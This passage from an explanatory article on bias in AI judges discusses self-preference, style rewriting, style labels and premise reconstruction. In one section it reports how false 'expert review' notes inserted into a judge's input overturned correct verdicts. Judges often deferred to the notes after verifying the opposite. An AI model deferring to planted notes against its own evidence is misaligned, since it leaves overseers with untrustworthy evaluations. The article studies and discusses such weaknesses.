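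Another possible cause is that the paraphrasing weakened the rival's answer. The first experiment replaced words with synonyms only in the judge's own answer, and the second paraphrased only the rival's, so any rewriting that slightly weakens a text would reduce self-preference in the first and increase it in the second. The outside judges and human raters largely rule this out for the synonyms, but Mahbub and Feng report no such check for the paraphrases, which changed far more of the text. The model that wrote the paraphrases had also rejected the rival's option, and may have restated the case for it less well.

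The main limitation of style neutralization is that the common style was the judge's own. A neutral rewriter would put both answers into a third style, so any damage from rewriting would affect both. Mahbub and Feng note that they did not explore what happens when both reasons change.

### Crossing the answers with the reasons

Mahbub and Feng then test style against belief. In the original harmful cases, the judge had chosen a wrong option and given a reason for it, while the rival had chosen the right option and given a reason for that. For the new test, each model wrote a reason for the option the other had chosen. The judge then saw the wrong option it believed in with a reason in the rival's words, and the right option with a reason in its own words.

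The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the right option once they had written the reason for it. The two weaker ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, chose the wrong option more often. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the stronger models recognise their own writing and prefer it even when it contradicts their earlier choice, while the rival's reason reinforces the weaker models' original belief.

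The five judges could have produced the same pattern by responding only to the quality of the reasons, without any recognition. A strong model probably writes better reasons than most of its rivals. Crossing gives its better reason to the right option and the rival's poorer one to the wrong option, so accuracy should rise. For a weak model, crossing replaces a strong rival's reason for the right option with the weak model's own, so accuracy should fall.

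Testing judges that had written neither reason could settle the matter. If they also moved towards the right option when a strong model argued for it, the reason itself would be the likely cause. Mahbub and Feng do not report this comparison, but their results show that changing the reason can change a judge's verdict on the option it believed in, so shared belief does not determine the outcome.

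### A third style for both answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had two models answer 500 general chatbot requests. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote all the answers in a style that belonged to neither model, either "attractive" or humorous. Each model then judged its own rewritten answers against the other's.

General requests usually have no answer key, so Chen and colleagues used a panel of other models as the reference. Their measure is

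DBG = share of comparisons the judge awards to its own answers − share the panel awards to those answers

If a judge picks its own answers in 60% of the comparisons and the panel picks them in 50%, the score is 10 percentage points. The panel originally had three members, but DeepSeek-V3 was excluded from it for this test because it had done the rewriting.

| Judge | Style of the rewritten answers | Self-preference before, points | Self-preference after, points |
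|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base model) | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

A base model has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The largest fall, for the small Llama model, equals about 57 of the 500 comparisons. The falls for the two large models equal about ten and four comparisons, which could easily be chance. All four models still showed some self-preference, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers may account for some of it.

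A common style reduced self-preference here but increased it in Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing experiment. The experiments differ in whether both answers were rewritten and in the kind of questions used. A model that has chosen option A on a reading test is committed to a definite claim, but two helpful replies to a general request may not contradict each other, so shared belief has less opportunity to affect the judgment.

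A lower DBG score does not necessarily mean more accurate verdicts. The measure compares two totals, so a judge could award itself the same share of wins as the panel does while disagreeing about which answers deserved to win. The panel is also only a stand-in for human judgment. Chen and colleagues found that the original three-member panel agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 requests. To check that the rewriting had kept the content, they compared numerical representations of the meaning of the original and rewritten answers and found that they overlapped closely. That is a weak test for arguments, because deleting a hedge or a "not" may barely change such a representation.

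*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) offers a way to separate the two influences that these experiments mix. The researchers count how often a judge firmly prefers its own answer to an equally good one, then subtract how often it shows an equally firm preference between other models' answers of the same quality. The subtracted count captures general tastes, such as a liking for length or a certain style. Someone studying rhetoric in arguments would want to keep that count.

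An even stricter common style would make two answers identical except for their content. *Fairness or Fluency?*, a study of judges working in several languages, created such pairs by having GPT-4.1 put a correct and an incorrect answer in the same sentence frame, taken from the judge's own way of answering. The study used these versions only to calculate perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The judges never compared them, so the study does not test neutralization.

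One of its examples still shows how a shared frame can favour one side. The question was about actions that are permissible in themselves, and the frame ended with "regardless of its consequences". That phrase fits the correct answer, that the action is permissible apart from its effects, but contradicts the incorrect answer, that the action is permissible only because of its effects. A judge could reject the incorrect version because of a contradiction that the rewriter introduced.

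The perplexity results also suggest that familiar wording explains only part of a judge's preferences. For the judge M-Prometheus 14B, the correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation (the correlation squared). The pairs differed in language as well as content, so the share may be different for two letters in English.

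### Rewriting solutions that the judge had misgraded

*RealMath-Eval* tests a common style on texts graded individually rather than compared in pairs. It uses 224 handwritten exam solutions by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems, which experts marked. Language models then marked the same solutions using the experts' step-by-step rubric. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the expert's exact score for 37.7% of them and was at least two points off for 28.7%. A second human marker, given 50 of the solutions, matched the first on 82% and never differed by two points or more.

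The same judge did better on 224 solutions written by language models, and was off by at least two points on only 12.8% of them. Students write less neatly and uniformly than models, so style might explain the difference. To test this, the researchers had a model rewrite 72 student solutions in a standard textbook format, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had misgraded by two points or more.

The rewriter was instructed to keep every error, omission and shortcut in a solution and to change only the notation, layout and phrasing. It was not given the problem, which made it less likely to correct a solution by accident. An argument rewriter could likewise work without being told the issue in dispute, although it could soon infer the issue from a text such as a letter about a cycle lane.

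Rewriting made little difference. Of the 72 solutions, 64 (88.9%) still received scores at least two points away from the expert's. The other eight were now less than two points away, and two of them matched exactly, raising exact agreement from 0% to 2.8%. *RealMath-Eval* concludes that judges struggle with the substance of student reasoning as well as its presentation.

Even this small improvement may not come from the rewriting. Suppose an expert gives a solution 5 points, and the judge's score varies between 6 and 7 from one run to the next. If the judge gives it 7, the solution counts as a failure, and a second run that gives it 6 looks like an improvement even if the text is unchanged. Choosing only failures makes such apparent improvements likely, and the researchers do not report marking the original 72 solutions a second time. Their separate analysis of Gemini 3 Pro's large errors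 covers 64 solutions, eight fewer than the set they rewrote. They do not explain this difference, which is as large as the whole improvement.

Testing only failures also hides any harm from rewriting. Exact agreement started at 0%, so it could not fall. The judge had marked most of the 224 solutions to within two points, and rewriting might have made some of those scores worse. Because the test left those solutions out, it does not show whether rewriting every solution would have raised or lowered overall accuracy.

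The result does not measure style sensitivity either. In one of the published examples, Gemini 3 Pro gave 11 points to a solution worth 2. If rewriting had lowered that score to 5, style would have had a large effect, but the solution would still count as misgraded by two points or more. *RealMath-Eval* does not report how far the scores moved.

The examples suggest why plain wording would not help much. In one solution, the student wrote 2 sin 2x where sin 2x was correct. The judge identified the mistake but still gave credit for later steps that followed from it. The expert gave no credit for those steps. In another, a student stated the sides of a triangle without showing the algebra needed to find them. The judge treated the algebra as done and gave 14 out of 14, while the expert gave 9. These disagreements are about how charitably to read a solution and how heavily to penalise a mistake,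 and a faithful rewrite does not resolve either question.

Other remedies also failed on the same benchmark. Telling the judge to check every step before scoring raised its share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. The failure of rewriting is therefore weak evidence against rewriting in particular.

The uniform textbook style may even have encouraged generous marking. The rewriter added step labels and phrases such as "it follows that". When a student has skipped a step, such phrases can make the gap look like a deduction, as an added "therefore" does in the Mill Street letter.

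The rewriting was partly meant to make the text more familiar to a language model, but it may also not have done that. In a related check, the researchers rewrote individual steps in the same way and measured their perplexity with three small models. It rose for all three, in one case from 25 to 401. *RealMath-Eval* interprets this as evidence that student reasoning remains surprising however it is presented. But the same content in a more familiar style should have been somewhat easier to predict, so the rise may mean that the rewriting introduced odd wording.

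### Agreement with the conclusion

Neither test used texts written to persuade. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness, tone or length, and the students were trying to solve problems. The experiments therefore cannot show how much a neutral rewrite would reduce the effect of rhetoric on an argument judge's scores, and are more informative about what remains after the rewrite.

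Shared belief matters more for arguments than for reading tests. Mahbub and Feng's judges had to say which answer was correct, so they had to rely partly on their own view of the question. Mahbub and Feng argue that removing the bias completely is impossible, because the judge's decisions would have to be independent of what it believes to be correct. They think the realistic aim is to stop it relying too heavily on those beliefs. A judge does not need to rely on its own beliefs to assess validity, although it would need some to assess whether the premises are true as well.

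A perfectly faithful rewrite can make this bias more damaging. A judge that likes cycle lanes might have to compare the fire-engine letter with a badly reasoned letter in favour of the lane. Suppose the judge gives the fire-engine letter three extra points for better reasoning, and gives the other letter four for supporting the lane. If the fire-engine letter is also more ornate and gets two points for that, its margin is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and it wins. Once both letters are plain, its margin is 3 − 4 = −1, and it loses. Style sensitivity has fallen to zero, but the verdict is now wrong because the judge's preference for ornate writing had been offsetting its preference for the lane.

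If the other letter were the ornate one, the fire-engine letter would lose by three points before the rewrite and by one afterwards, so the verdict would be wrong both times. Neutralization would help only where the rhetoric, rather than the judge's preference for one side, had decided the verdict. The effect on discrimination therefore depends on how often the better-reasoned argument is also the more ornate one, and on how strong the judge's preference is. Researchers could measure that preference by asking the judge for its opinion on the issue before showing it any letters.

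Comparing two arguments for the same conclusion avoids part of the problem. When two letters both oppose the lane, their conclusion gives a judge that supports the lane no reason to favour either one, though the judge may still prefer one letter's premises.

Such pairs also provide a harder test of whether judges can still tell better answers from worse ones after a remedy is applied. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges increasingly strict instructions not to reward the mere appearance of citations. Under the strictest instructions, the commercial judges never preferred the worse-cited answer when two answers had equivalent content, and they remained at least 93% accurate when one answer was clearly wrong. The risk was that a judge told to ignore presentation might call a tie when both answers were correct but one had more complete or more specific support. A neutral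 rewrite could cause the same error if it cut the details that made one argument's support better.

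## Labelling the style for the judge instead of removing it

A neutral rewrite can lose details, and the judge cannot recover them. Labelling avoids this risk by leaving the text unchanged. A separate model reads the argument and attaches a note about its style, such as "overconfident wording; give no credit for certainty". The judge then reads the original text together with the note.

Ji and colleagues built a labelling model of this kind, along with SciStyleBench, a collection of research ideas for testing it. Research ideas are closer to everyday arguments than mathematics problems are, because no answer key shows which idea is best. But they differ from arguments in that they propose a study rather than defend a conclusion.

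### Fifteen versions of each idea

SciStyleBench starts with 600 ideas from papers at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 14 variants of each idea, so each has 15 versions, including the original. The table shows six of these versions for an invented idea.

| Version | What changes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Rhetoric removed | Count cyclists on 20 streets before and after the council paints cycle lanes, to see whether the lanes attract cyclists. |
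| Paraphrased | Wording only | To learn whether cycle lanes attract cyclists, we compare bicycle numbers on 20 streets before and after the council adds lanes. |
| Overconfident | More certainty | Counting cyclists on 20 streets before and after the council paints cycle lanes will prove once and for all whether the lanes attract cyclists. |
| Hollow | Substance removed, persuasive wording kept | Our bold new study will reveal how cycle lanes attract cyclists and change how cities think about their streets. |
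| Flawed | Logical weakness added | Count cyclists on 20 streets in January, paint the lanes and count again in July. Any increase shows that the lanes attract cyclists. |
| Enriched | Substance added | Count cyclists on 20 streets before and after the council paints cycle lanes, and on 20 similar streets without lanes to allow for the weather. |

Four more versions change only the style, by adding length, a grand vision, claims of novelty or promises of practical use. Another four combine several changes, for example a flawed method with overconfident wording.

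The judges scored all 9,000 texts in three settings. In the first, they saw only the idea. In the second, they also saw titles and abstracts from a fixed set of papers in the idea's field. In the third, they saw the idea with the titles and abstracts of the 50 papers most relevant to it. Every version of an idea came with the same papers in the same order.

Two annotators compared samples of the restyled versions with their sources and found the scientific content intact in about 93% of them. Of the 40 plain versions, which amount to a small test of neutral rewriting, 38 kept the content and 37 seemed to be of the same quality as the source. The versions that combined a grand vision, novelty and practical promises did worst. Of 40, 35 kept the content and 33 seemed to be of the same quality. A judge that scores such a version differently may therefore sometimes be responding to changed content.

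### The three measures

The judges gave each text separate scores for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. The Style Bias Index (SBI) compares these scores across versions with the same substance. If J is the judge's score, then

SBI = average of |(J(styled) − J(plain)) − (J(paraphrase) − J(plain))|

where the average runs over ideas and the five qualities. Suppose a judge gives the plain idea about cycle lanes 5, the paraphrase 6 and the overconfident version 7. The index for that idea is |(7 − 5) − (6 − 5)| = |2 − 1| = 1. If the plain version had scored 2 instead, the index would be |(7 − 2) − (6 − 2)| = |5 − 4| = 1 again. The plain score makes no difference because it appears in both brackets and cancels:

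SBI = average of |J(styled) − J(paraphrase)|

Ji and colleagues describe the plain version as the neutral reference, but their formula measures distance from the paraphrase. This helps cancel out a general liking for DeepSeek-V3's prose, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote both the paraphrase and the text compared with it. However, a paraphrase can keep much of the original's rhetoric, and conference papers tend to have some. A judge that gave the overconfident version and the paraphrase 8 each, and the plain version 4, would have an index of zero even though plain wording lowered the score by four points. The index therefore differs from style sensitivity, which compares ornate texts with plain ones, and it cannot show how much a neutral rewrite would change the scores.

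The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the better idea higher:

SRR = pairs with J(better) > J(worse) / all pairs

The three kinds of pair are enriched against plain, plain against hollow, and plain against flawed. If the judge gives the enriched version 7, the plain 5, the hollow 5 and the flawed 4, it ranks two of the three pairs correctly and scores 0.67, because the tie between plain and hollow counts as a failure.

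The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) applies the same formula to pairs in which a good idea in plain wording competes with a weak one in persuasive wording. Suppose the judge gives 5 to the plain idea, 6 to a hollow version with grand claims, and 4 to a flawed version with overconfident wording. The plain idea beats only the flawed version, so the AWR is 0.5.

A judge can do well on AWR without assessing substance. The weaker idea always has the persuasive wording, so a judge that only marked down persuasive wording would score 1.00. On SRR, the same judge would get the plain and hollow pairs right, because the hollow version keeps its persuasive wording, but it could tie on the rest and score 0.33. Its SBI would be high, because the index counts penalties for style as well as rewards. Readers can detect such a judge by checking all three measures together rather than AWR alone.

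### How the extractor works

The labelling model, called SciStyleExtractor, receives the idea I and any background papers K. It returns three things: a style type t, the deviation δ from a neutral presentation, and an instruction h that warns the judge against a particular bias. In symbols,

(t, δ, h) = f(I, K)

y = J(I, K; t, δ, h)

where f is the extractor and y the judge's scores. For a padded text, the extractor might return the type "verbose", note that the change affects style rather than substance, and instruct the judge not to reward elaboration. The judge itself needs no new training. Unlike the detector that Yang and colleagues trained to review finished verdicts, the extractor does its work before the judge decides anything.

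Ji and colleagues built the extractor from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with 2,000 training pairs. During training, a "teacher" judge sees the idea with an ideal label and a "student" judge sees it with the extractor's label. Training adjusts the extractor to bring the student's scores closer to the teacher's. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ P_T(y) × log(P_T(y) / P_S(y))

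where P_T(y) and P_S(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to output y. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

This objective does not directly reward equal scores for different styles. If the teacher still prefers overconfident ideas after reading an ideal label, a perfectly trained extractor will reproduce that preference.

### A small fall in bias and a large rise in discrimination

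Across four general-purpose judges and the three settings, the extractor lowered average SBI from 0.566 to 0.501. SRR rose from 0.504 to 0.759 and AWR from 0.554 to 0.899. Each figure in the table is the average of one judge's published results over the three settings.

| Judge | SBI, no label | SBI, label | SRR, no label | SRR, label | AWR, no label | AWR, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.639 | 0.379 | 0.800 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.953 |
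| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.979 | 0.624 | 0.143 | 0.570 | 0.117 | 0.943 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.278 | 0.506 | 0.457 | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.369 | 0.494 | 0.617 | 0.693 | 0.633 | 0.833 |

Bias fell by only about a ninth on average, and it rose for the two larger judges. The average fell only because of Llama 3.1 8B, which was by far the most biased judge without labels. Across the other judges, average SBI rose from 0.43 to 0.46. Bias fell proportionally most for Qwen3.5-4B, perhaps because the extractor is a version of the same model and its labels suit that judge best.

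SBI could have risen for the larger judges without style misleading them more. Qwen3.5-27B ranked fewer than half the SRR pairs correctly without labels, which suggests that many of its scores were tied. If the labels led it to use more of the scale, the gaps between good and bad ideas would widen, and so would the gaps between styles. The clarity scores also make SBI harder to interpret. Without labels, style moved the judges' clarity scores by 1.185 and their feasibility scores by 0.702, more than any of the others. Padding does make a text less clear, so some of the movement in clarity is correct. Style should not move the scores of a judge that rates only an argument's validity.

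The averages leave out two judges that their developers had adapted for scientific work. With the extractor, AI-Scientist-Llama3.1-8B's SBI rose from 0.273 to 0.691 and its SRR from 0.307 to 0.780. The other judge, OpenReviewer, had scores that fell sharply when it was given papers from the idea's field. In that setting, Ji and colleagues also tested it with labels written by a strong general-purpose model instead of the trained extractor. Its SBI fell to 0.006, the lowest value in the experiment, and its SRR and AWR were both 0.000, which made it in effect the imaginary judge A. The trained extractor hardly helped, with an SRR of 0.020 and an AWR of 0.030. When OpenReviewer was instead given papers chosen for each idea, the extractor raised its SRR from 0.020 to 0.560 and its AWR from 0.170 to 0.740.

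Style also affects which ideas get selected. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the result with the plain ranking, 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30 changed. Versions moved by 2.8 places on average with the extractor and 2.1 without it, so the extractor did not make rankings steadier overall. Some of that movement is desirable, because a flawed version should drop.

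The judges in SciStyleBench are mostly small or mid-sized, but stronger models are also swayed by confident writing. In *Style over Substance?*, six reviewing models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, consistently favoured the more confident of two versions of a paper. Claude Opus 5 wrote both versions.

### Whether the labels give away the answer

The extractor had a much larger effect on discrimination than on bias, even though a label that describes only style should mainly help with pairs that differ in style. Such a label offers little help when a judge compares the plain version with the flawed one, since the important difference is in the reasoning.

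Distrust of persuasive wording alone cannot explain the whole gain. Suppose the three kinds of SRR pair are equally common. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.883 with labels. Ranking every plain and hollow pair correctly would contribute 0.333, so at least 0.550 had to come from the flawed and enriched pairs. It therefore got at least 0.550/0.667, or 82%, of those right. Without labels it scored 0.457, so it got at most 69% of them right, even if it failed on every hollow pair. Because its accuracy on the flawed and enriched pairs rose, the labels must have helped it recognise substance.

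One possible reason is that the labels reveal it. Ji and colleagues do not list the style types the extractor can return, but their catalogue of "single-style" variants includes hollow and flawed alongside verbose and overconfident. If "flawed" is one of the extractor's types, the judge is told that the reasoning is bad before evaluating it. Leaving out hollow and flawed would not fully solve the problem, because the extractor also labels changes as stylistic or substantive, and an idea without the usual "stylistic" label would stand out.

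The results with the general-purpose model's labels fit this suspicion. These labels had the same three parts, but the model had not been trained to write them, and they raised average SRR only from 0.504 to 0.560, compared with 0.759 for the trained extractor. The extractor was trained to imitate ideal labels, and whoever writes an ideal label for this collection can know how DeepSeek-V3 altered the text. But training may also have produced better warnings. The general-purpose model's labels nearly doubled SBI, to 0.999, and Ji and colleagues suspect overcorrection. With these labels, Qwen3.5-4B came close to the judge that merely punishes persuasive wording, with an AWR of 1.000, an SRR of 0.497 and an SBI of 1.279.

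A simple test would be to give the judge the labels without the ideas. If the judge could still rank the enriched version above the plain one and the plain one above the flawed one, the labels alone would reveal the correct ranking. Researchers could also give the flawed version the label that belongs to a sound idea in the same style and see how much of the gain remains.

An extractor that spots flawed reasoning could be useful, but it would be a second judge, and it may be less accurate on the flaws in a resident's letter than on those DeepSeek-V3 inserted on request. The result would also no longer show that knowing a text's style helps a judge disregard that style.

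### When the label is wrong

Judges tend to give notes like these a lot of weight. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that could run code and inspect results themselves to check whether an AI system had completed a computer task, such as moving records between databases. The researchers added a false note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the judge and the type of task, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it.

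The judges often had the right evidence. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had reached the new database and still marked the work as failed. In between 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

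Those notes concerned success or failure. A label such as "verbose" is much less of a verdict, though "hollow" would come closer to one if applied to a sound letter. For example, a resident might write passionately about cycling on Mill Street and give the council's count in the second paragraph. If the extractor registers the passion but misses the count, its label could lead the judge to dismiss good evidence that is still in the text.

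The wording of the label could reduce this danger. Brown and colleagues found that a note asserting a fault moved the judge far more than a note asking it to check for one, and that "definitely" moved it more than "might". A label such as "check whether the writer supports the claim about cyclists" should therefore do less damage when it is wrong than "this letter is overconfident", though it may also help less when it is right.

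### Styles the extractor has not seen

Ji and colleagues don't report testing the extractor on a style they had kept out of training. The benchmark has a fixed set of styles, and results on those styles give little indication of how well the extractor would handle sarcasm, false modesty or a sentimental anecdote.

Evidence from related tools is discouraging. Yin and colleagues found that a detector built by Yang and colleagues made judges less accurate in five of nine cases involving biases it had not been trained on, although it helped against invented citations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested a text-based detector of altered style on three question sets that were new to it and reported an AUC of 0.641. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen altered text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection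 1. Only the questions were unfamiliar in this test, and an unfamiliar style could be even harder to detect.

A written instruction is easier to extend to new styles, since each one only needs a description. But a general warning about style did little in SciStyleBench. When Ji and colleagues asked the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring, average SBI rose slightly, to 0.581, while SRR reached 0.551 and AWR 0.571.

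### Labelling compared with rewriting

Labelling keeps all the information in the text, including hedges, sources and testimony that rewriting could lose or distort. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers compared 282 scientific claims with versions reworded by a language model, and judged 81.8% of the new versions consistent with the original. The figure was 74.5% for rewrites meant to convince reviewers and up to 90.0% for other kinds. The researchers' agreement was low (a kappa of 0.25), so people checking a rewrite may not notice the same losses.

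The drawback of keeping the full text is that the rhetoric stays too, as it did when Weston and Sukhbaatar showed a model the original prompt beside the cleaned one. A label has to counteract the wording while the judge is reading it, which may partly explain why SBI fell so little.

A model that rewrites answers can also pass a hidden verdict to the judge. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* tested TRACE, which uses one call to convert each answer into a record without citation formatting and a second call to compare the records. In each test pair, both answers were correct, but the plainly written one gave its full chain of support and the one with citations left out a necessary step. Two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 pairs. Judges given a very strict warning about citations mostly called a tie, and GPT-5.5 chose the plain answer only 2% of the time. With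 TRACE, the three commercial judges chose the plain answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons.

The recovery shows that removing style need not remove quality. But the record includes an entry for missing support, so the first call identifies the fault that separates the two answers. The researchers acknowledge that this call may do part of the assessment. A neutral rewrite in continuous prose has no such entry, though a rewriter can make similar decisions less visibly. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instructs its rewriter to remove "unsupported certainty" from research ideas, so the rewriter has to decide which claims have support.

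*TIGER* trains a small model to propose ideas that suit a particular researcher's taste. A scoring model rates a neutral rewrite of each idea, so that the small model cannot earn a higher score through persuasive wording alone. In 45 of 76 pairs, GPT-5.6 Terra, playing the researcher, preferred the idea from this system to the one from a version without rewriting. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. The comparison also measures how good the ideas seemed, not how accurately the scoring model judged them. Gu and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether the rewrites preserve content.

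Labelling also takes one extra call per text, but it is probably cheaper to run than rewriting because a label is only a few phrases long. TRACE used 3.7 to 4.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single judging call, and cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much. But the extractor had to be trained first, and might need more training for each new kind of rhetoric. A rewriter needs only instructions, and it can put a sarcastic letter into plain prose without a label for sarcasm, if it interprets the writer's meaning correctly.

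SciStyleBench could support a direct comparison of the two methods. A rewriter would put all 15 versions of each idea into plain prose without being told which version was which, and the same judges would score the results. The flawed and hollow versions would matter most, because a rewriter that repaired them would lower SRR, while one that removed the grand claims but kept the faults would give the judge a fair chance to find those faults.

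## Reconstructing premises and conclusion before rating

Structure-first prompting has the judge write out an argument's premises and conclusion before scoring it. This gives the judge a method for assessing the reasoning, whereas a style label only flags the wording. Rhetorical questions and sneers don't belong in a list of premises, so a score based on the list should depend less on them.

### Six steps and two letters

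With a full prompt, the judge finds the conclusion, lists the stated premises, adds the unstated ones the argument relies on, tests whether the conclusion follows, rates how credible each premise is, and then gives a score. The score comes last because a score given first could not draw on the analysis, and the judge would probably use the analysis to defend that score. *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* (2024) uses a shorter prompt, in which GPT-3.5-turbo follows a worked example to explain the logical relations in a text and then name the fallacy.

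The fire-engine letter is a good argument to try the steps on. For a bad argument, here is an ornate version of the fallacy about the empty street:

> Imagine a Mill Street where nobody wanted a cycle lane. You would hardly see a bicycle from one week to the next! Now look out of your window. Hardly a bicycle. Need I go on? Nobody wants this lane.

| Step | Fire-engine letter | Empty-street letter |
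|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The council should not build the lane. | Nobody wants a lane. |
| Stated premises | The lane would block fire engines. The council should not build anything that blocks fire engines. | If nobody wanted a lane, hardly anyone would cycle on Mill Street. Hardly anyone cycles there. |
| Unstated premises | None | None |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Yes | No. People may want a lane and avoid the street because it is dangerous. |
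| Are the premises credible? | Yes, if the lane really would block fire engines | Yes, both |
| Score out of 10 (invented) | 9 | 2 |

Both premises of the empty-street letter may well be true, so a judge that checked only the facts would pass it. The inference is faulty, which is easier to see in the list than in the letter.

The empty-street letter has a gap, but the judge adds no premise to fill it. The letter's author has already explained how the empty street is supposed to show that nobody wants a lane, and the explanation is wrong. A new premise would replace the author's reasoning with someone else's.

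Supplying an unstated premise is hard for models even when the author relies on one. *Missci* (2024) studies claims that misrepresent a scientific publication and are connected to its findings only by a fallacious premise. Models classified the fallacy more reliably when given the dataset's version of that premise than when using versions they had written, which fit less clearly into any one fallacy type.

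### Giving the inference to a solver

A model that lists the premises correctly can still misjudge whether the conclusion follows. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) used a program to make this judgment. Their goal was to detect criticisms in peer reviews that are wrong about the paper or rest on a wrong premise. Such criticisms made up 15.2% of those their annotators checked.

In their method, a model reads the criticism and the paper, and reconstructs the criticism as premises and a conclusion. It also translates them into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about things and their properties. For the fire-engine letter, let l stand for the lane, B(x) for "x blocks fire engines" and S(x) for "the council should build x". The symbol ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The letter becomes

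B(l)

∀x (B(x) → ¬S(x))

therefore ¬S(l)

A solver is a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas all true together. To test the letter's argument, it takes the premises and S(l), the negation of the conclusion. The general premise applies to everything, including the lane, so together with B(l) it implies ¬S(l), which contradicts S(l). No possible situation makes all three formulas true, so the argument is valid.

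For the empty-street letter, let N mean "nobody wants a lane" and H mean "hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street". The premises are N → H and H, and the negation of the conclusion is ¬N. All three are true if somebody wants a lane and hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street, so the solver finds a counterexample and the argument is invalid. The solver receives only the formulas, so rhetoric can affect its result only by changing them.

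If a reconstruction is invalid, or if its conclusion is also one of its premises, the method returns it to the model for revision. Otherwise, a model translates the formulas back into English, and a model judges whether the translation is faithful to the original criticism. If it is not, the method returns the reconstruction with an explanation. The process ends when a version passes both tests or after ten rounds.

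| Reconstructions of reviewers' criticisms | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89.5% | 100% |
| Average faithfulness, rated by people out of 5 | 2.91 | 4.47 |
| Passed both the validity and the faithfulness test | 36.9% | 93.5% |

A faithfulness rating of 4 means one or two minor details need changing, and a 3 means more do. Feedback improved faithfulness far more than validity. Without feedback, the model usually produced a valid argument, but it often wasn't the argument the reviewer had made.

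In one example, a reviewer suggested that the authors could have tried a cheaper method and that the results would be interesting. Without feedback, the conclusion in the model's reconstruction was that the authors should have tried it. The premises supported that conclusion, but it was stronger than the reviewer's claim. With feedback, the conclusion was that the cheaper method would have been interesting to evaluate.

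The faithfulness test can miss omissions from the original argument. Another reviewer complained that a paper left open whether a model can split unfamiliar problems into parts and what makes it combine the partial answers correctly. The final reconstruction asserts only the complaint about splitting, presumably because this is enough to prove that the paper lacks insight on key questions. Ryu and colleagues consider this reconstruction faithful. But if the paper did answer the question about splitting, a judge that read only the reconstruction would reject the criticism without considering the other complaint.

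### Agreement with human judgments

Fifteen graduate students rated criticisms from reviews of 40 machine-learning papers. When a criticism gave reasons, they rated it as a whole for factual accuracy and then rated each premise in its reconstruction. Eight models did the same. The table compares the students' ratings with those of four models.

| Model | F1, whole criticism | F1, combined premises | Kappa, whole criticism | Kappa, combined premises |
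|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.157 | 0.462 | 0.120 | 0.261 |
| GPT-5 | 0.218 | 0.481 | 0.182 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.137 | 0.466 | 0.124 | 0.402 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.146 | 0.298 | 0.091 | 0.176 |

F1 has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a model flags most of the criticisms that people flagged as misinformed and few others. The version of kappa used here penalises large disagreements on the five-point ratings more than small ones.

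Agreement with the students rose for every model, but some of the increase may not reflect better judgment. The students and the models rated the same list of premises, so they no longer had to agree on what the criticism claimed. For the F1 figures, a single false premise makes the whole criticism count as misinformed. This probably puts more criticisms in that class, and F1 tends to be higher for common classes. Kappa, which uses the average of the premise ratings, also rose, so the larger class cannot explain the whole increase. The students also skipped the premises of any reconstruction they had rated below 4 for faithfulness, which leaves out the cases where the method had failed.

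How the judge combines its premise ratings can change the verdict. If it rates three premises 5, 5 and 1 out of 5, the average of 3.7 would pass, but a rule that every premise must pass would reject the argument. Rejection is right if the conclusion needs all three premises. But if an argument gives two independent reasons and only one is bad, the other may be enough to support the conclusion.

*ReviewScore* therefore supports judging premises one at a time, at least for criticisms of scientific papers. It does not show how this affects sensitivity to style, because the researchers did not compare differently worded versions of the same criticism.

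### Charitable and strict reconstruction

Every reconstruction this method produced was valid, so a validity score could no longer separate good arguments from bad ones, and the judge has to rate the premises instead. This works well in peer review, where the judge can often check a premise against the paper and many of the premises the model adds to complete the inference are trivially true. But in letters to a council, the added premise is often the one in dispute.

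A strict reconstruction adds nothing and tests the argument as written. The table compares it with a charitable one.

| Letter | Strict | Charitable | Premise added by the charitable judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-engine letter | Valid | Valid | None |
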